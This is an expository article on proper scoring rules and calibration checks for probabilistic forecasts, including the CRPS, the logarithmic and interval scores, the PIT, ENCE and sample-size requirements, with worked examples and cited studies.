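Suppose the outcome is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the forecast is normal with the correct mean and standard deviation s. The expected continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is lowest at s = σ, where it equals σ/√π, or about 0.564σ. Doubling the forecast's spread from there adds 0.092σ to the expected loss, while halving it adds 0.046σ. Under the logarithmic score, halving the spread instead adds about 2.5 times as much to the expected loss as doubling it.

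The factor of two between 0.092 and 0.046 follows from the formula for the excess CRPS, which is the integral of the squared difference between the stated and true cumulative distributions. This integral stays the same if the two distributions are swapped, and it grows in proportion if both are stretched. A spread that is k times too wide therefore always produces k times as much excess CRPS as one that is k times too narrow, whatever the shape of the distribution.

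In *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025) prove that the CRPS penalises forecasts that are too narrow less than forecasts that are too wide, in every family of distributions that differ only in scale. The Dawid–Sebastiani score always does the opposite. For the logarithmic score, the direction depends on the family. It penalises forecasts that are too wide less for normal, exponential and Laplace distributions, but more for the inverse gamma.

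The CRPS penalizes extreme overconfidence very lightly. A forecaster who has the right mean and claims no uncertainty gets an expected loss of 0.798σ, which is only 0.234σ above the best possible. A forecaster whose spread is 2.83 times too wide gets the same loss. The logarithmic score would give the claim of certainty an infinite loss. An auditor whose main worry is overconfidence shouldn't rely on the CRPS alone.

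This difference affects what a forecaster should report. If a forecaster can't tell calm days (a true spread of 1 degree) from equally common stormy ones (3 degrees), the best normal forecast has a spread of 2.24 under the logarithmic score and 1.88 under the CRPS. The exact mixture of the two distributions would score better under both, but a forecast of the form "12, give or take s" can't express it.

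Buchweitz and colleagues found the same pattern in real forecasts of Covid-19 deaths and of retail sales. Teams that stated relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, and the reverse was generally true of teams that stated narrow ones. Among the Covid-19 forecasters, one team rose from sixth under the logarithmic score to second under the CRPS, and another fell from fourth to eighth. The combined forecast of all the teams came first under both scores.

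Gneiting and Raftery used 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five simulations that agreed too closely, with a typical error 1.55 times the typical spread. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied every spread by a common factor, and the best factor was 1.62 under the CRPS and 2.41 under the logarithmic score. They attribute the higher factor to a number of cases in which the five simulations nearly coincided. The higher factor limits the logarithmic score's loss in those cases, but it also widens the spread of every other forecast.

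### When one case is ten times noisier than another

The excess CRPS contains the factor σ, so the same relative mistake raises the score more in a noisier case. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, use two outcomes with standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Doubling the predicted spread adds 0.0092 to the CRPS of the first and 0.092 to that of the second. An average over both therefore mostly reflects the error on the second.

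CRPS and the logarithmic score can rank two models differently. Suppose model A states the right spread for the noisy outcome and three times the right spread for the quiet one, while model B states the right spread for the quiet outcome and 1.5 times the right spread for the noisy one. Model A has the lower average CRPS, with an excess of 0.0133 against 0.0140, though its error is much larger relative to the correct spread. The logarithmic score favors model B, with an average excess of 0.064 nats against 0.327 for model A.

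Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if a small error, measured relative to the true spread, raises the expected loss by the same amount at every scale. The logarithmic score has this property because the increase in expected loss from misstating the spread depends only on the ratio of stated to true spread. They don't require the loss itself to be the same at every scale, because such a score wouldn't reward sharp forecasts.

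For errors of the same relative size, the noisy outcome in this example counts 100 times as much as the quiet one under squared error and ten times as much under the CRPS. Under the quadratic score for densities, the quiet outcome counts ten times as much as the noisy one. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) includes the quadratic score among the common scores for numerical predictions.

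An obvious repair is to divide the CRPS by the stated spread, but then forecasters could always lower their expected loss by stating a larger spread. The scaled CRPS of Bolin and Wallin adds a logarithm to stop this. Write D for E|X − X′|, the average distance between two draws, which is 2s/√π for a normal distribution. Then

scaled CRPS = E|X − y|/D + ½ ln D.

Like the Gaussian NLL, the scaled CRPS adds a penalty for the stated spread to the size of the miss relative to that spread. Replacing its absolute distances with squared ones gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score. For a normal outcome and a forecast with the right mean, doubling the spread raises the expected score (lower is better) by 0.137 and halving it raises the score by 0.235, whatever the true σ. The scaled CRPS therefore penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, as the logarithmic score does, but less harshly. Like the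 CRPS, it can be computed from the forecast's draws alone, but it has no finite value for a forecast with zero spread.

Bolin and Wallin tested the logarithmic score, the CRPS and the scaled CRPS on 500 simulated series of 600 values whose noise level kept changing. They counted how often each score ranked the true model above models with the wrong spread. The logarithmic score and the scaled CRPS performed almost identically, and the CRPS did considerably worse. With enough data, all three would rank the true model first, but with limited data the noisiest values dominate the average CRPS.

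They also fitted a model to pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS, so about a tenth of the segments accounted for much of the score.

Whether all predictions should count equally depends on the application. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes. A locally scale-invariant score would remove the weighting by population, so a person in a small county would count for more than a person in a large one. If the harm from an error grows with the number of disease cases, the CRPS is the better choice. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2023) gives extreme rainfall as an example of the opposite situation. Each place has built its drains and bridges for the rain it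 usually gets, so accuracy matters as much in a dry region as in a wet one.

### Scoring a stated range

Many forecasters give only a range. A central 90% range runs from a lower end l, which the outcome should fall below 5% of the time, to an upper end u, which it should exceed 5% of the time. More generally, for a central range with coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

(u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

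and just the width u − l if the outcome falls inside. For a 90% range α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome misses the range costs 20.

The score is proper because of how the penalty for a miss compares with the penalty for width. Moving the upper end out by a small amount always adds that amount to the total penalty, but subtracts 20 times as much whenever the outcome lies beyond the end. The move reduces the average penalty until the outcome lies beyond the upper end exactly one time in 20. The same holds at the lower end.

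For an outcome with a standard normal distribution and a range centred on zero, the expected scores are as follows.

| Half-width of the stated 90% range | Actual coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 57.6% | 1.60 | 4.81 | 6.41 |
| 1.645 (correct) | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 6.00 | 0.02 | 6.02 |

The penalty for a miss has to grow with the distance between the outcome and the predicted range. Suppose the total penalty were instead c times the width of the range, plus a flat 1 for any miss. For a normal outcome with a standard deviation above 0.4/c, the best range would then be a single point, so forecasters would claim certainty in the cases where they knew least. Gneiting and Raftery trace a published paradox about interval estimates to a loss of this kind.

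They also simulated a series in which the noise at each step depends on the current value, and scored 100,000 forecasts from each of three methods for stating a 95% range.

| Method | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the true spread at each step | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same range at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

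Coverage doesn't distinguish the three methods. Average width ranks the last method best, which shrinks its range to a single point when the noise is greatest. Only the interval score ranks the correct ranges first.

The interval score depends only on the two ends of the range, so it doesn't measure how the forecaster spreads probability between them. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) shows that averaging the scores for several ranges, with the right weights and enough evenly spaced levels, approximates the CRPS, which scores the whole distribution. *QuantSightBench* (2026) tests language models on 90% ranges because a single range is easier to ask for than several.

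Range scores also need a surprisingly large number of cases, because overconfidence shows up mainly in rare misses that carry large penalties. In *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series*, Corani, Damato and colleagues (2026) compared the true distribution, a standard normal, with an overconfident one whose standard deviation was 0.85. In one test, they scored each distribution's 99th percentile on 100,000 simulated test sets. With four outcomes per set, the overconfident distribution won on 91% of the sets, even though the true distribution had the lower average loss. The overconfident distribution still won most sets with 28 outcomes per set, but the true distribution won most with 100. Corani and colleagues conclude that average scores are more reliable than win rates, average ranks or medians.

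### Quantities of very different size

A set of questions may ask for the populations of both a village and a country. The interval score, like the CRPS, has the units of the answer, so the score on the country question will largely determine the average. Taking logarithms of the range and the outcome before scoring removes this effect. For a range from l to u and an outcome y, the width becomes ln(u/l), and an outcome above the range adds a penalty of (2/α) ln(y/u).

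Suppose the 90% range is 80 to 125 and the answer is 150. The ordinary interval score is 45 + 20 × 25 = 545, or 545 million if all three numbers are in millions. The log-scale score is ln(125/80) + 20 ln(150/125), or about 4.09, in both cases.

This version is still proper because a logarithm keeps numbers in order, so the 95th percentile of a quantity becomes the 95th percentile of its logarithm. Gneiting and Raftery's general theorem covers any transformation that never reverses the order. The auditor has to choose the transformation before seeing the outcomes. The logarithm works only for positive quantities.

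Scoring on the log scale also makes the wording of the question matter more. A range of 80 to 125 new infections has a log width of 0.446. If there have been 10,000 infections so far, the same belief stated as a total is 10,080 to 10,125, which has a log width of 0.0045. On the ordinary scale the width is 45 either way, and *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* counts this among the advantages of the ordinary interval score.

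The logarithmic score requires no such choice. Converting every forecaster's density to the log scale changes all their losses on a given case by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) shows that this holds for any smooth transformation, while rankings under other scores may change, and recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation. The result applies to full densities, and an auditor who asks for the mean and spread of the logarithm instead of the quantity itself is asking for a different forecast.

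When the data contain several series, another option is to divide each series' scores by a fixed scaling factor that reflects the series' size, such as its average in the training data or its typical change from one period to the next. Corani and colleagues found that different scaling factors led to the same choice of model in their data on sporadic product demand, even though choosing a factor looks arbitrary.

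### Outliers

A single faulty reading can decide a comparison under both the CRPS and the logarithmic score. Bolin and Wallin give an example with outcomes of 0 and 0.5. One model predicts 0 ± 0.01 and 5 ± 0.8, and the other predicts 0 ± 0.1 and 4.9 ± 0.85. Both are badly wrong about the second outcome, but the first model is much sharper on the first outcome. The logarithmic score and the CRPS still rank the second model higher because its miss on the second outcome is slightly less bad, whereas the scaled CRPS ranks the first model higher.

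Discarding the worst losses changes which forecast scores best. If an auditor drops the worst 5% of each forecaster's cases and averages the Gaussian NLL over the rest, a forecaster predicting a normally distributed outcome scores best by stating a standard deviation 0.87 times the true one.

Bolin and Wallin offer a proper alternative that caps every distance in the CRPS at a fixed value c, so beyond some point a worse miss adds nothing to the loss. Because c is in the units of the outcome, the cap gives little protection against an outcome that lies many standard deviations from the predicted mean in a case with very little noise. To their knowledge, it was an open question how to build a proper score that protects against such outcomes.

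Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2024), in *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics*, used such scores to fit models of spatial data. When the data contained outliers, the capped scores led to better predictions. They also introduced a "root score", whose sensitivity to outliers lies between those of the CRPS and the scaled CRPS.

Capping the score makes sense if the extreme outcomes are recording errors. If they are real, they may be the best evidence that the stated spreads are too small, and a capped score will largely hide that evidence.

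### Weights that depend on the outcome

Auditors often want to know how much better a forecaster is than some simple reference, such as the historical average. The usual answer is a skill score,

1 − (forecaster's average loss)/(reference's average loss),

which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than the reference. Jolliffe and Stephenson explain when this is safe. If the reference's loss is a constant that comes from other data, dividing by it changes nothing and the skill score is proper. If it comes from the outcomes under evaluation, the skill score is no longer proper, although the problem fades as the number of cases grows.

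If a reference forecast is always 90% heads for the bent coin, which lands heads with probability 0.7, its squared error is 0.01 after heads and 0.81 after tails. Dividing a single forecast's squared error by the reference's makes heads count 81 times as much as tails, so the best probability to state rises from 0.7 to 0.995. Averaging before dividing weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Corani and colleagues therefore trust relative scores only on long test sets.

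The same thing happens if an auditor gives extra weight to the outcomes that matter most. Suppose storms come on one day in ten, and the auditor multiplies the Brier score by ten on stormy days. A forecaster who knows the true rate should now say 53%. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues point to a proper way of emphasising extremes, the threshold-weighted CRPS, which puts the weight inside the integral:

∫ w(x)(F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx.

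Here the weight w(x) applies to the threshold x, such as 50 millimetres of rain, and the score includes every threshold on every day, wet or dry. Weights on whole cases are also safe if the auditor fixes them in advance and they don't depend on the outcome or the forecaster's statement.

### Matching the score to the purpose

An auditor should choose the score before seeing any results, because choosing it afterward can decide which model wins. If the forecasts have no single use, it makes sense to report several scores, as *ScoringBench* (2026) does for models that predict from tables of data. If one model wins under the logarithmic score and another under the CRPS, the second may be overconfident, or the first may do better on the less noisy cases.

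| Purpose | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check a mean and error bar, with quiet and noisy cases counting equally | Gaussian NLL | A few extreme misses can decide the result |
| Measure error in the units of the outcome, or compare with single-value forecasts | CRPS | Noisy cases dominate, and overconfidence is cheap |
| Score a set of draws, with quiet and noisy cases counting equally | Scaled CRPS | Fails if the stated spread is zero |
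| Check a stated range | Interval score | Needs many cases and ignores the inside of the range |
| Check ranges for positive quantities of very different size | Interval score on the log scale | Depends on how the question defines the quantity |
| Limit the effect of faulty outcomes | CRPS with capped distances | Hides real extreme misses |
| Emphasise extreme outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Someone has to choose the weights in advance |

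## Checking calibration once the score is computed

A forecaster can have a lower average loss because its cases are easier. Suppose every day at one station is calm, with a true spread of 1 degree, and the forecaster always states a spread of 2 degrees. Its average Gaussian NLL is 1.737 nats. At a second station, calm days and stormy days with a true spread of 3 degrees are equally common, as in the earlier example. A forecaster who states the right spread every day there averages 1.968 nats. The second forecaster scores worse because stormy days are harder to predict, but the two averages alone don't show that.

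### Splitting the score into three parts

Two reference forecasts help to separate the causes. One is the recalibrated forecast. For each statement the forecaster makes, collect all the cases that got this statement and put the actual distribution of their outcomes in its place. The other is what meteorologists call climatology, which is the distribution of outcomes over all cases, stated every time. Then

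average loss = MCB − DSC + UNC,

where

- MCB, the miscalibration, is the forecaster's average loss minus that of the recalibrated forecast,
- DSC, the discrimination, is the loss of climatology minus that of the recalibrated forecast,
- UNC, the uncertainty, is the loss of climatology.

The equation holds simply because the terms cancel. Propriety adds the useful fact that neither MCB nor DSC can be negative. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* derives this for every strictly proper score with finitely many possible outcomes. Gneiting and Resin (2022), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, work out the case of numerical outcomes, including forecasts of a single feature of the distribution, such as its mean or a quantile.

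The rest of this section uses the second station as an example. In this example, the true mean is 12 degrees every day and every forecaster knows it, so they only have to predict the spread. The outcomes have a variance of 5 across all days, so climatology for the Gaussian NLL is a forecast with mean 12 and variance 5.

| Variance stated on calm and stormy days | MCB | DSC | UNC | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
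| 1 and 9 (correct) | 0 | 0.255 | 2.224 | 1.968 |
| 5 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 2.224 | 2.224 |
| 0.5 and 4.5 | 0.153 | 0.255 | 2.224 | 2.122 |

The model whose stated variance is always 5 has no miscalibration under this score. It scores 0.255 nats a day worse than the correct forecaster, as calculated earlier, and this gap comes entirely from a lack of discrimination. The model in the last row is overconfident every day, with half the correct variance, but still scores better than the calibrated constant model. It is also easy to correct by doubling all its variances, while no such adjustment helps the constant model.

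Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) explain in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* why recalibration can remove miscalibration but can't restore a distinction that the model has dropped. Recalibration can use only the information still present in the model's prediction. They call the resulting loss the grouping term and show that calibration checks cannot detect it. In their example, a yes-or-no version of the constant spread, an event has probability 0.9 in half the cases and 0.1 in the other half, and the model always predicts 0.5. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 comes from lost information.

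The 0.255 nats can count as lost information or as noise, depending on which inputs are available. The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the available inputs in the same way. To estimate the grouping term, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest comparing the model with a stronger reference model that sees the same inputs. Without a reference model, an auditor knows how much the model discriminates but can't tell how much better it could have done with those inputs.

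### What the auditor sees in the pooled record

The constant model's forecast is the same every day: a normal distribution with mean 12 and variance 5, or a standard deviation of 2.24 degrees. The table shows the results of the usual diagnostics for a very large number of cases. An auditor who doesn't know about the two kinds of day sees only the column for all days.

| Diagnostic | Calm days | Stormy days | All days | Target |
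|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT values between 0.4 and 0.6 | 42.9% | 15.0% | 28.9% | 20% |
| PIT values below 0.1 or above 0.9 | 0.4% | 33.9% | 17.2% | 20% |
| Coverage of the 50% range | 86.8% | 38.5% | 62.7% | 50% |
| Coverage of the 90% range | 99.98% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 90% |
| Mean squared standardised error | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Root mean squared error (degrees) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Loss in excess of the correct forecast (nats) | 0.405 | 0.106 | 0.255 | 0 |

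### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the stated cumulative distribution evaluated at the outcome,

u = F(y).

Let u be the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 12 degrees and standard deviation 2, a reading of 13 gives u = 0.69 and a reading of 17 gives u = 0.994. If the stated distributions are right, the values of u are spread evenly between 0 and 1, however much the forecasts differ from day to day. The auditor can therefore plot the u values from all the forecasts in one histogram, which should be flat. A U shape means too many outcomes fell in the tails, so the stated spreads are too narrow. A hump in the middle means the spreads are too wide, and a slope means the stated means are biased.

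When a forecast is a set of simulations, weather services use a discrete version of the histogram, based on the outcome's rank among the simulations. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) gives 20 to 50 as the typical number of simulations.

For the constant model, the pooled histogram has a hump in the middle and a slight rise at each end. An auditor would probably conclude that the spreads are too wide, which is true only on calm days. The hump appears because a mixture of two normal distributions is not itself normal. If the model gave that exact mixture as its forecast every day, the histogram would be flat, but the model would have no more information about which days are stormy. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (Graziani, Rosner and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about an ideal weather model and a forecaster who uses only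 historical averages. Both have flat histograms, and they differ only in the information they use.

A histogram can be flat even when the stated spreads are unrelated to the errors. In *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019) construct a model whose spreads are random. The outcomes are standard normal. For each case, the model draws an independent standard normal number, takes its absolute value as the scale, and states a Cauchy distribution (a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails) centred on zero. The ratio of two independent standard normal variables follows a Cauchy distribution, so the PIT values are exactly uniform.

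Errors can also cancel over time. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who checks the histogram after a full year. If the forecasts run too warm in the first half and too cold in the second, the histogram for the year can look flat.

### Coverage

Coverage at level λ is the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated central ranges with probability λ. It contains no information beyond the PIT values, because an outcome lies inside the central range exactly when

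|2u − 1| ≤ λ.

Folding the PIT in this way discards whether the outcome was above or below the forecast. If a forecast has the right spread but its mean is one standard deviation too high, its 90% ranges cover 74% of outcomes. A forecast with the right mean but a spread about a third too narrow has the same coverage. The unfolded PIT histogram would be sloped for the first forecast and U-shaped for the second.

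The 90% ranges of the constant model cover 89.0% of all days. An auditor would need about 3,500 cases to distinguish this from 90% at two standard errors, and even then would not learn that coverage is nearly complete on calm days and only 78% on stormy ones. With the 50% ranges, the auditor can detect the problem after about 60 cases. Checking several levels therefore helps, but the auditor has to allow for the number of tests. Ten independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

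Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, recommends testing the whole coverage curve at once with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between actual and stated coverage at any level. With n independent cases and a false alarm rate of α, the gap should stay below about

√(ln(2/α)/(2n)),

or 0.071 for a year of daily forecasts at 5%. The coverage of the constant model is too high by as much as 0.13, so it fails.

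For safety-critical uses, Valentin prefers a one-sided version that rejects a model only when coverage is too low, since ranges that are too wide only make a system cautious. Here the threshold for a year of data is 0.064. The constant model's shortfall is never more than about 0.023, so it would usually pass, even though it understates the spread by a quarter on every stormy day. The one-sided test doesn't penalize the excess coverage on calm days, and that excess offsets most of the shortfall on stormy ones.

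### Standardised errors

A standardised error is the miss divided by the stated spread,

z = (y − m)/s.

If the means and spreads are right, z² averages 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. An average of 4 means the errors are about twice as large as stated, and an average of 0.25 means they are about half as large. Pernot (2023) bases a set of checks on z² in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*.

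A common alternative compares the mean squared error with the mean stated variance, but it ignores which error belongs to which spread. *Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (Pernot, 2023) includes a test data set of 5,000 cases whose correct spreads were shuffled at random. The variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the mean stated variance, close to the ideal value of 1. The variance of the standardised errors, which should also be near 1, was 53.8 because some large errors now had tiny spreads.

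The constant model passes this check exactly. Its mean squared standardised error (the average z²) is 0.2 on calm days and 1.8 on stormy ones, and the overall average is 1. Levi and colleagues propose repairing overconfident models by multiplying all the spreads by one factor, chosen to minimise the NLL on separate data. The best factor is the square root of the average z². For the constant model this is 1, so the repair changes nothing.

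### Error against stated spread, in bins

To find out whether large stated spreads go with large errors, Levi and colleagues require that, among all cases with a stated variance of σ², the mean squared error is also σ². Exact values rarely repeat, so they sort the cases by stated spread and cut the list into bins of equal size. For each bin they calculate the root mean variance (RMV), which is the square root of the average stated variance, and the root mean squared error (RMSE). The expected normalised calibration error is the average relative gap over the N bins,

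ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

ENCE is one of the two most prominent calibration measures for numerical predictions, according to *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025). Levi and colleagues introduced it because predictions can score well on measures based only on coverage even when their spreads are unrelated to the errors, as in the Cauchy example.

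Sorting by stated spread can't separate calm days from stormy ones for the constant model, because its spreads are all equal. Every bin then contains a random mix of both, so the RMV and the RMSE both tend to 2.24 and the ENCE tends to zero. Levi and colleagues acknowledge this case and suggest also reporting the coefficient of variation of the stated spreads, which is their standard deviation divided by their average. It is 0 for the constant model and 0.5 for the correct forecaster. But it doesn't depend on the outcomes, so a model that assigned spreads of 1 and 3 degrees to days at random would also get 0.5.

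With limited data ENCE has a different flaw. The RMSE in each bin fluctuates by chance, and the absolute value turns fluctuations in both directions into positive errors. For a calibrated model with normal errors, M cases and N bins, the expected ENCE is roughly

√(N/(πM)).

ENCE therefore rises with the number of bins, even when the model is perfectly calibrated. In *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* (Pernot, 2023), simulations with 5,000 perfectly calibrated cases and 36 bins gave an ENCE of 5%. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses 15 bins for its models of pulse signals. With that many bins, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 cases and 10% for 500. The constant model would score about 4% with 5,000 cases and 15 bins. Pernot mentions a chemistry paper that called an ENCE of 5% low.

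Two ENCE values are comparable only if they come from the same number of cases and the same bins. To test whether a value differs from what chance would produce, Pernot calculates ENCE for many numbers of bins, plots it against the square root of the number of bins, and extends the straight part of the plot back to zero bins. For a calibrated model, the intercept should be zero within its margin of error. In two materials data sets that other researchers had already recalibrated, the intercepts were 6% and 7%, so some real miscalibration remained. The number of bins matters little when the miscalibration is large. One of those data sets had an ENCE of about 30% before recalibration, and 15 bins were enough to detect the miscalibration.

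### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots what happened against what the forecaster stated. For a yes-or-no event, it plots the observed frequency against each stated probability. For error bars, Levi and colleagues plot the RMSE of each bin against its RMV, and the points of a calibrated model lie near the diagonal. Unlike the ENCE, the diagram shows whether the small spreads are too small or the large ones too large. The constant model gives a single point, which lies on the diagonal apart from chance variation.

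The choice of bins affects the picture. Gneiting and Resin use isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the outcomes, and the fit determines which cases to pool, so nobody has to choose bins by hand. The same fit gives estimates of MCB and DSC that are never negative, whereas estimates from arbitrary bins can be. In one of their examples, two models of butterfly populations are both reliable, but one discriminates much better.

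A diagram for variances has to use the squared differences between the outcomes and their stated means, as the RMSE does. Gneiting and Resin consider outcomes with variance 1 around a mean that itself varies from case to case with variance 1. A perfect forecaster states the right mean and a variance of 1 every time. If the auditor instead pools all the cases and computes the variance of the raw outcomes, the result is 2, and the perfect forecaster seems overconfident.

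### Consistency and adaptivity

Pernot distinguishes two ways to break down the average of z². Consistency means that z² averages 1 at every level of stated spread, and adaptivity means that it averages 1 at every value of the input features, such as season or pressure. ENCE and the usual reliability diagram group predictions by stated spread, so they test consistency.

The constant model is consistent because it has only one level of stated spread, and z² averages 1 at that level. It is not adaptive, because z² averages 0.2 on calm days and 1.8 on stormy ones. If the auditor groups the days by weather instead of by stated spread, the ENCE rises from zero to 45%.

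Pernot found the same pattern in a neural network's predictions of the energy needed to break 13,885 molecules into atoms. Overall, z² averaged 0.96. Pernot sorted the molecules in several ways, cut each list into 100 bins, and counted the bins whose 95% confidence interval for the average z² included 1. For calibrated uncertainties, about 95 should. The count was 86 when he sorted by stated uncertainty, but only 60 when he sorted by molecular mass and 62 when he sorted by the share of atoms other than carbon and hydrogen. For many of the lightest molecules, z² averaged about 0.5, so their stated uncertainties were about 1.4 times too large even though the overall average was close to 1.

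Using finer bins of the forecast doesn't solve this. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (2026) proves that a forecast can be calibrated in every bin while its errors still depend on another variable. The proof adds an error proportional to the variable's deviation from its average in the bin. These errors are positive when the variable is above that average and negative when it is below, so they cancel within each bin and the bin looks calibrated.

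The auditor must therefore choose which features to examine. For inputs such as images or text, Pernot suggests using a program that compresses them to a few numbers, or grouping by the predicted value. He rejected random groups for his own study. A random group will rarely isolate a local fault. At the second station, a random half of the days would contain about as many stormy days as calm ones, and z² would again average close to 1.

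### Sharpness subject to calibration

Sharpness is how concentrated the stated distributions are, regardless of the outcomes. In 2007, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Narrow error bars help only if the errors are as small as the bars imply.

The Gaussian NLL fits this principle closely. Its average over a record is

0.919 + (average of ln s) + ½ (average of z²),

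where the middle term measures sharpness. Among models whose z² averages 1, the loss is 1.419 plus the average of ln s, and the sharpest model wins. The average of ln s is 0.805 for the constant model and 0.549 for the correct forecaster, which accounts for the 0.255 nats between them.

Other measures of sharpness, such as average variance, can miss the difference between a forecaster who recognises storms and one who doesn't. Pal (2009), in *On a Conjectured Sharpness Principle for Probabilistic Forecasting with Calibration*, proved that a forecaster with perfectly uniform PIT values can't have a lower average variance than one who states the true distributions. But the two can tie if the stated means are all off by the same amount, which may be zero. They tie at the second station, where a forecaster who states the exact mixture every day has an average variance of 5, and so does the correct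 forecaster, whose variances are 1 and 9.

Sharpness also has no target value, so, like the loss itself, it is useful only for comparing models on the same days.

### How many cases a check needs

If the standardised errors are normal and the stated spreads are right, z² has a mean of 1 and a variance of 2. The average of n independent values then has a standard error of √(2/n). Suppose the true variance is 20% larger than stated, so that z² averages 1.2. The excess of 0.2 equals two standard errors when

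2√(2/n) = 0.2, or n = 200.

Valentin gives nearly the same result in terms of the standard deviation. Over n cases, a relative error of ε in the standard deviation produces a deviation of about ε√(2n) standard errors. For a 10% error and 200 cases, that is 2 standard errors.

With 200 cases, the auditor has about an even chance of detecting a deviation that large. An 80% chance takes about 450 cases. Halving the error in the variance quadruples the number of cases needed, so an even chance of detecting a 10% error takes 800 cases, and a 5% error takes 3,200. Comparing losses takes even more data. If the stated spread is 10% too wide, the average of z² is two standard errors from 1 after about 270 days, while comparing the NLL takes 830.

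Pernot advises at least 100 cases per bin for confidence intervals on z², but found that as many as 1,000 may be necessary if the errors have heavy tails, because a few large values of z² then dominate the average.

Each group needs enough cases of its own, so detecting a 20% variance error in each of 15 groups takes about 3,000 cases in total, and more to allow for false alarms across 15 tests. Larger errors can be detected with far fewer cases. At the second station, about 13 calm days and 13 stormy ones are enough to put each group's average z² two standard errors from 1. Testing only the overall average of z² would not reveal this fault even with a century of data, but an auditor who thinks to check stormy days separately can find it within a month.

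Very large samples create the opposite problem, because no model is exactly right and even a small error becomes statistically significant with enough cases. If a model's spread is only 3% too narrow, the error reaches two standard errors after about 2,200 cases. Valentin's remedy is to set a tolerance in advance, typically between 1 and 5 percentage points of coverage, and to reject a model only if the data show a larger shortfall.

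With a standard test, the auditor must also decide in advance how many cases to check. An auditor who instead tests every week and stops at the first bad result will reject calibrated models too often. Arnold and colleagues developed tests based on e-values, which allow continuous checking. An e-value works like the winnings from a bet against the model. Each new outcome multiplies the stake, and if the model is calibrated, the chance that the stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore check every day and reject the model as soon as the stake has grown that much.

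### What pooling has to assume

Every check so far pools different cases. If each input occurs only once, an auditor can't check the spread at that input without pooling. Suppose no pressure map ever repeats. In one possible world, half the maps have a spread of 1 degree and half a spread of 3, with no pattern to which maps have which. In another, every map has the same distribution, the mixture of those two. A forecaster who states the mixture every day is wrong about every map in the first world and right about every map in the second. But each map contributes only one outcome, and chance decides whether its miss is small or large, so the records from the two worlds have the same statistical properties and no test can tell them apart, however long they are.

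Pooling gets around this by assuming that similar inputs have similar spreads. That assumption is often reasonable, but the data can't confirm it for any single input.

The same obstacle limits what any method of stating ranges can guarantee. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) use the example of a doctor who gives each patient a 95% range for the effect of a drug. The doctor can guarantee 95% coverage on average over all patients without any assumption about how the data arise. But the ranges might never be right for patients under 25, if coverage for older patients is high enough to keep the average at 95%.

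Conditional coverage would mean that the ranges contain the true outcome 95% of the time for patients with any given set of features. Vovk, and Lei and Wasserman, showed that a method can guarantee this for every possible distribution only if its ranges have infinite expected length at almost every input that doesn't recur, a result Barber and colleagues restate. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for weaker goals, including estimating the mean or median outcome at a given input.

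Barber and colleagues also tried a compromise that requires 95% coverage in every subgroup containing at least 10% of patients. A crude way to achieve this is to give every patient a 99.5% range. Even if all the misses fell in one subgroup containing 10% of patients, they would affect only 5% of that subgroup. For normal errors, these ranges are 43% wider than 95% ranges. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can do essentially better than constructions of this kind.

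The result changes if the guarantee covers a limited collection of subgroups instead of all of them. Barber and colleagues give a method that works for groups of patients with similar features, and show that the ranges may have to be wider as the collection becomes more complex. An auditor faces a similar choice, and should name the groups that matter, each with enough cases to check, before looking at the outcomes.

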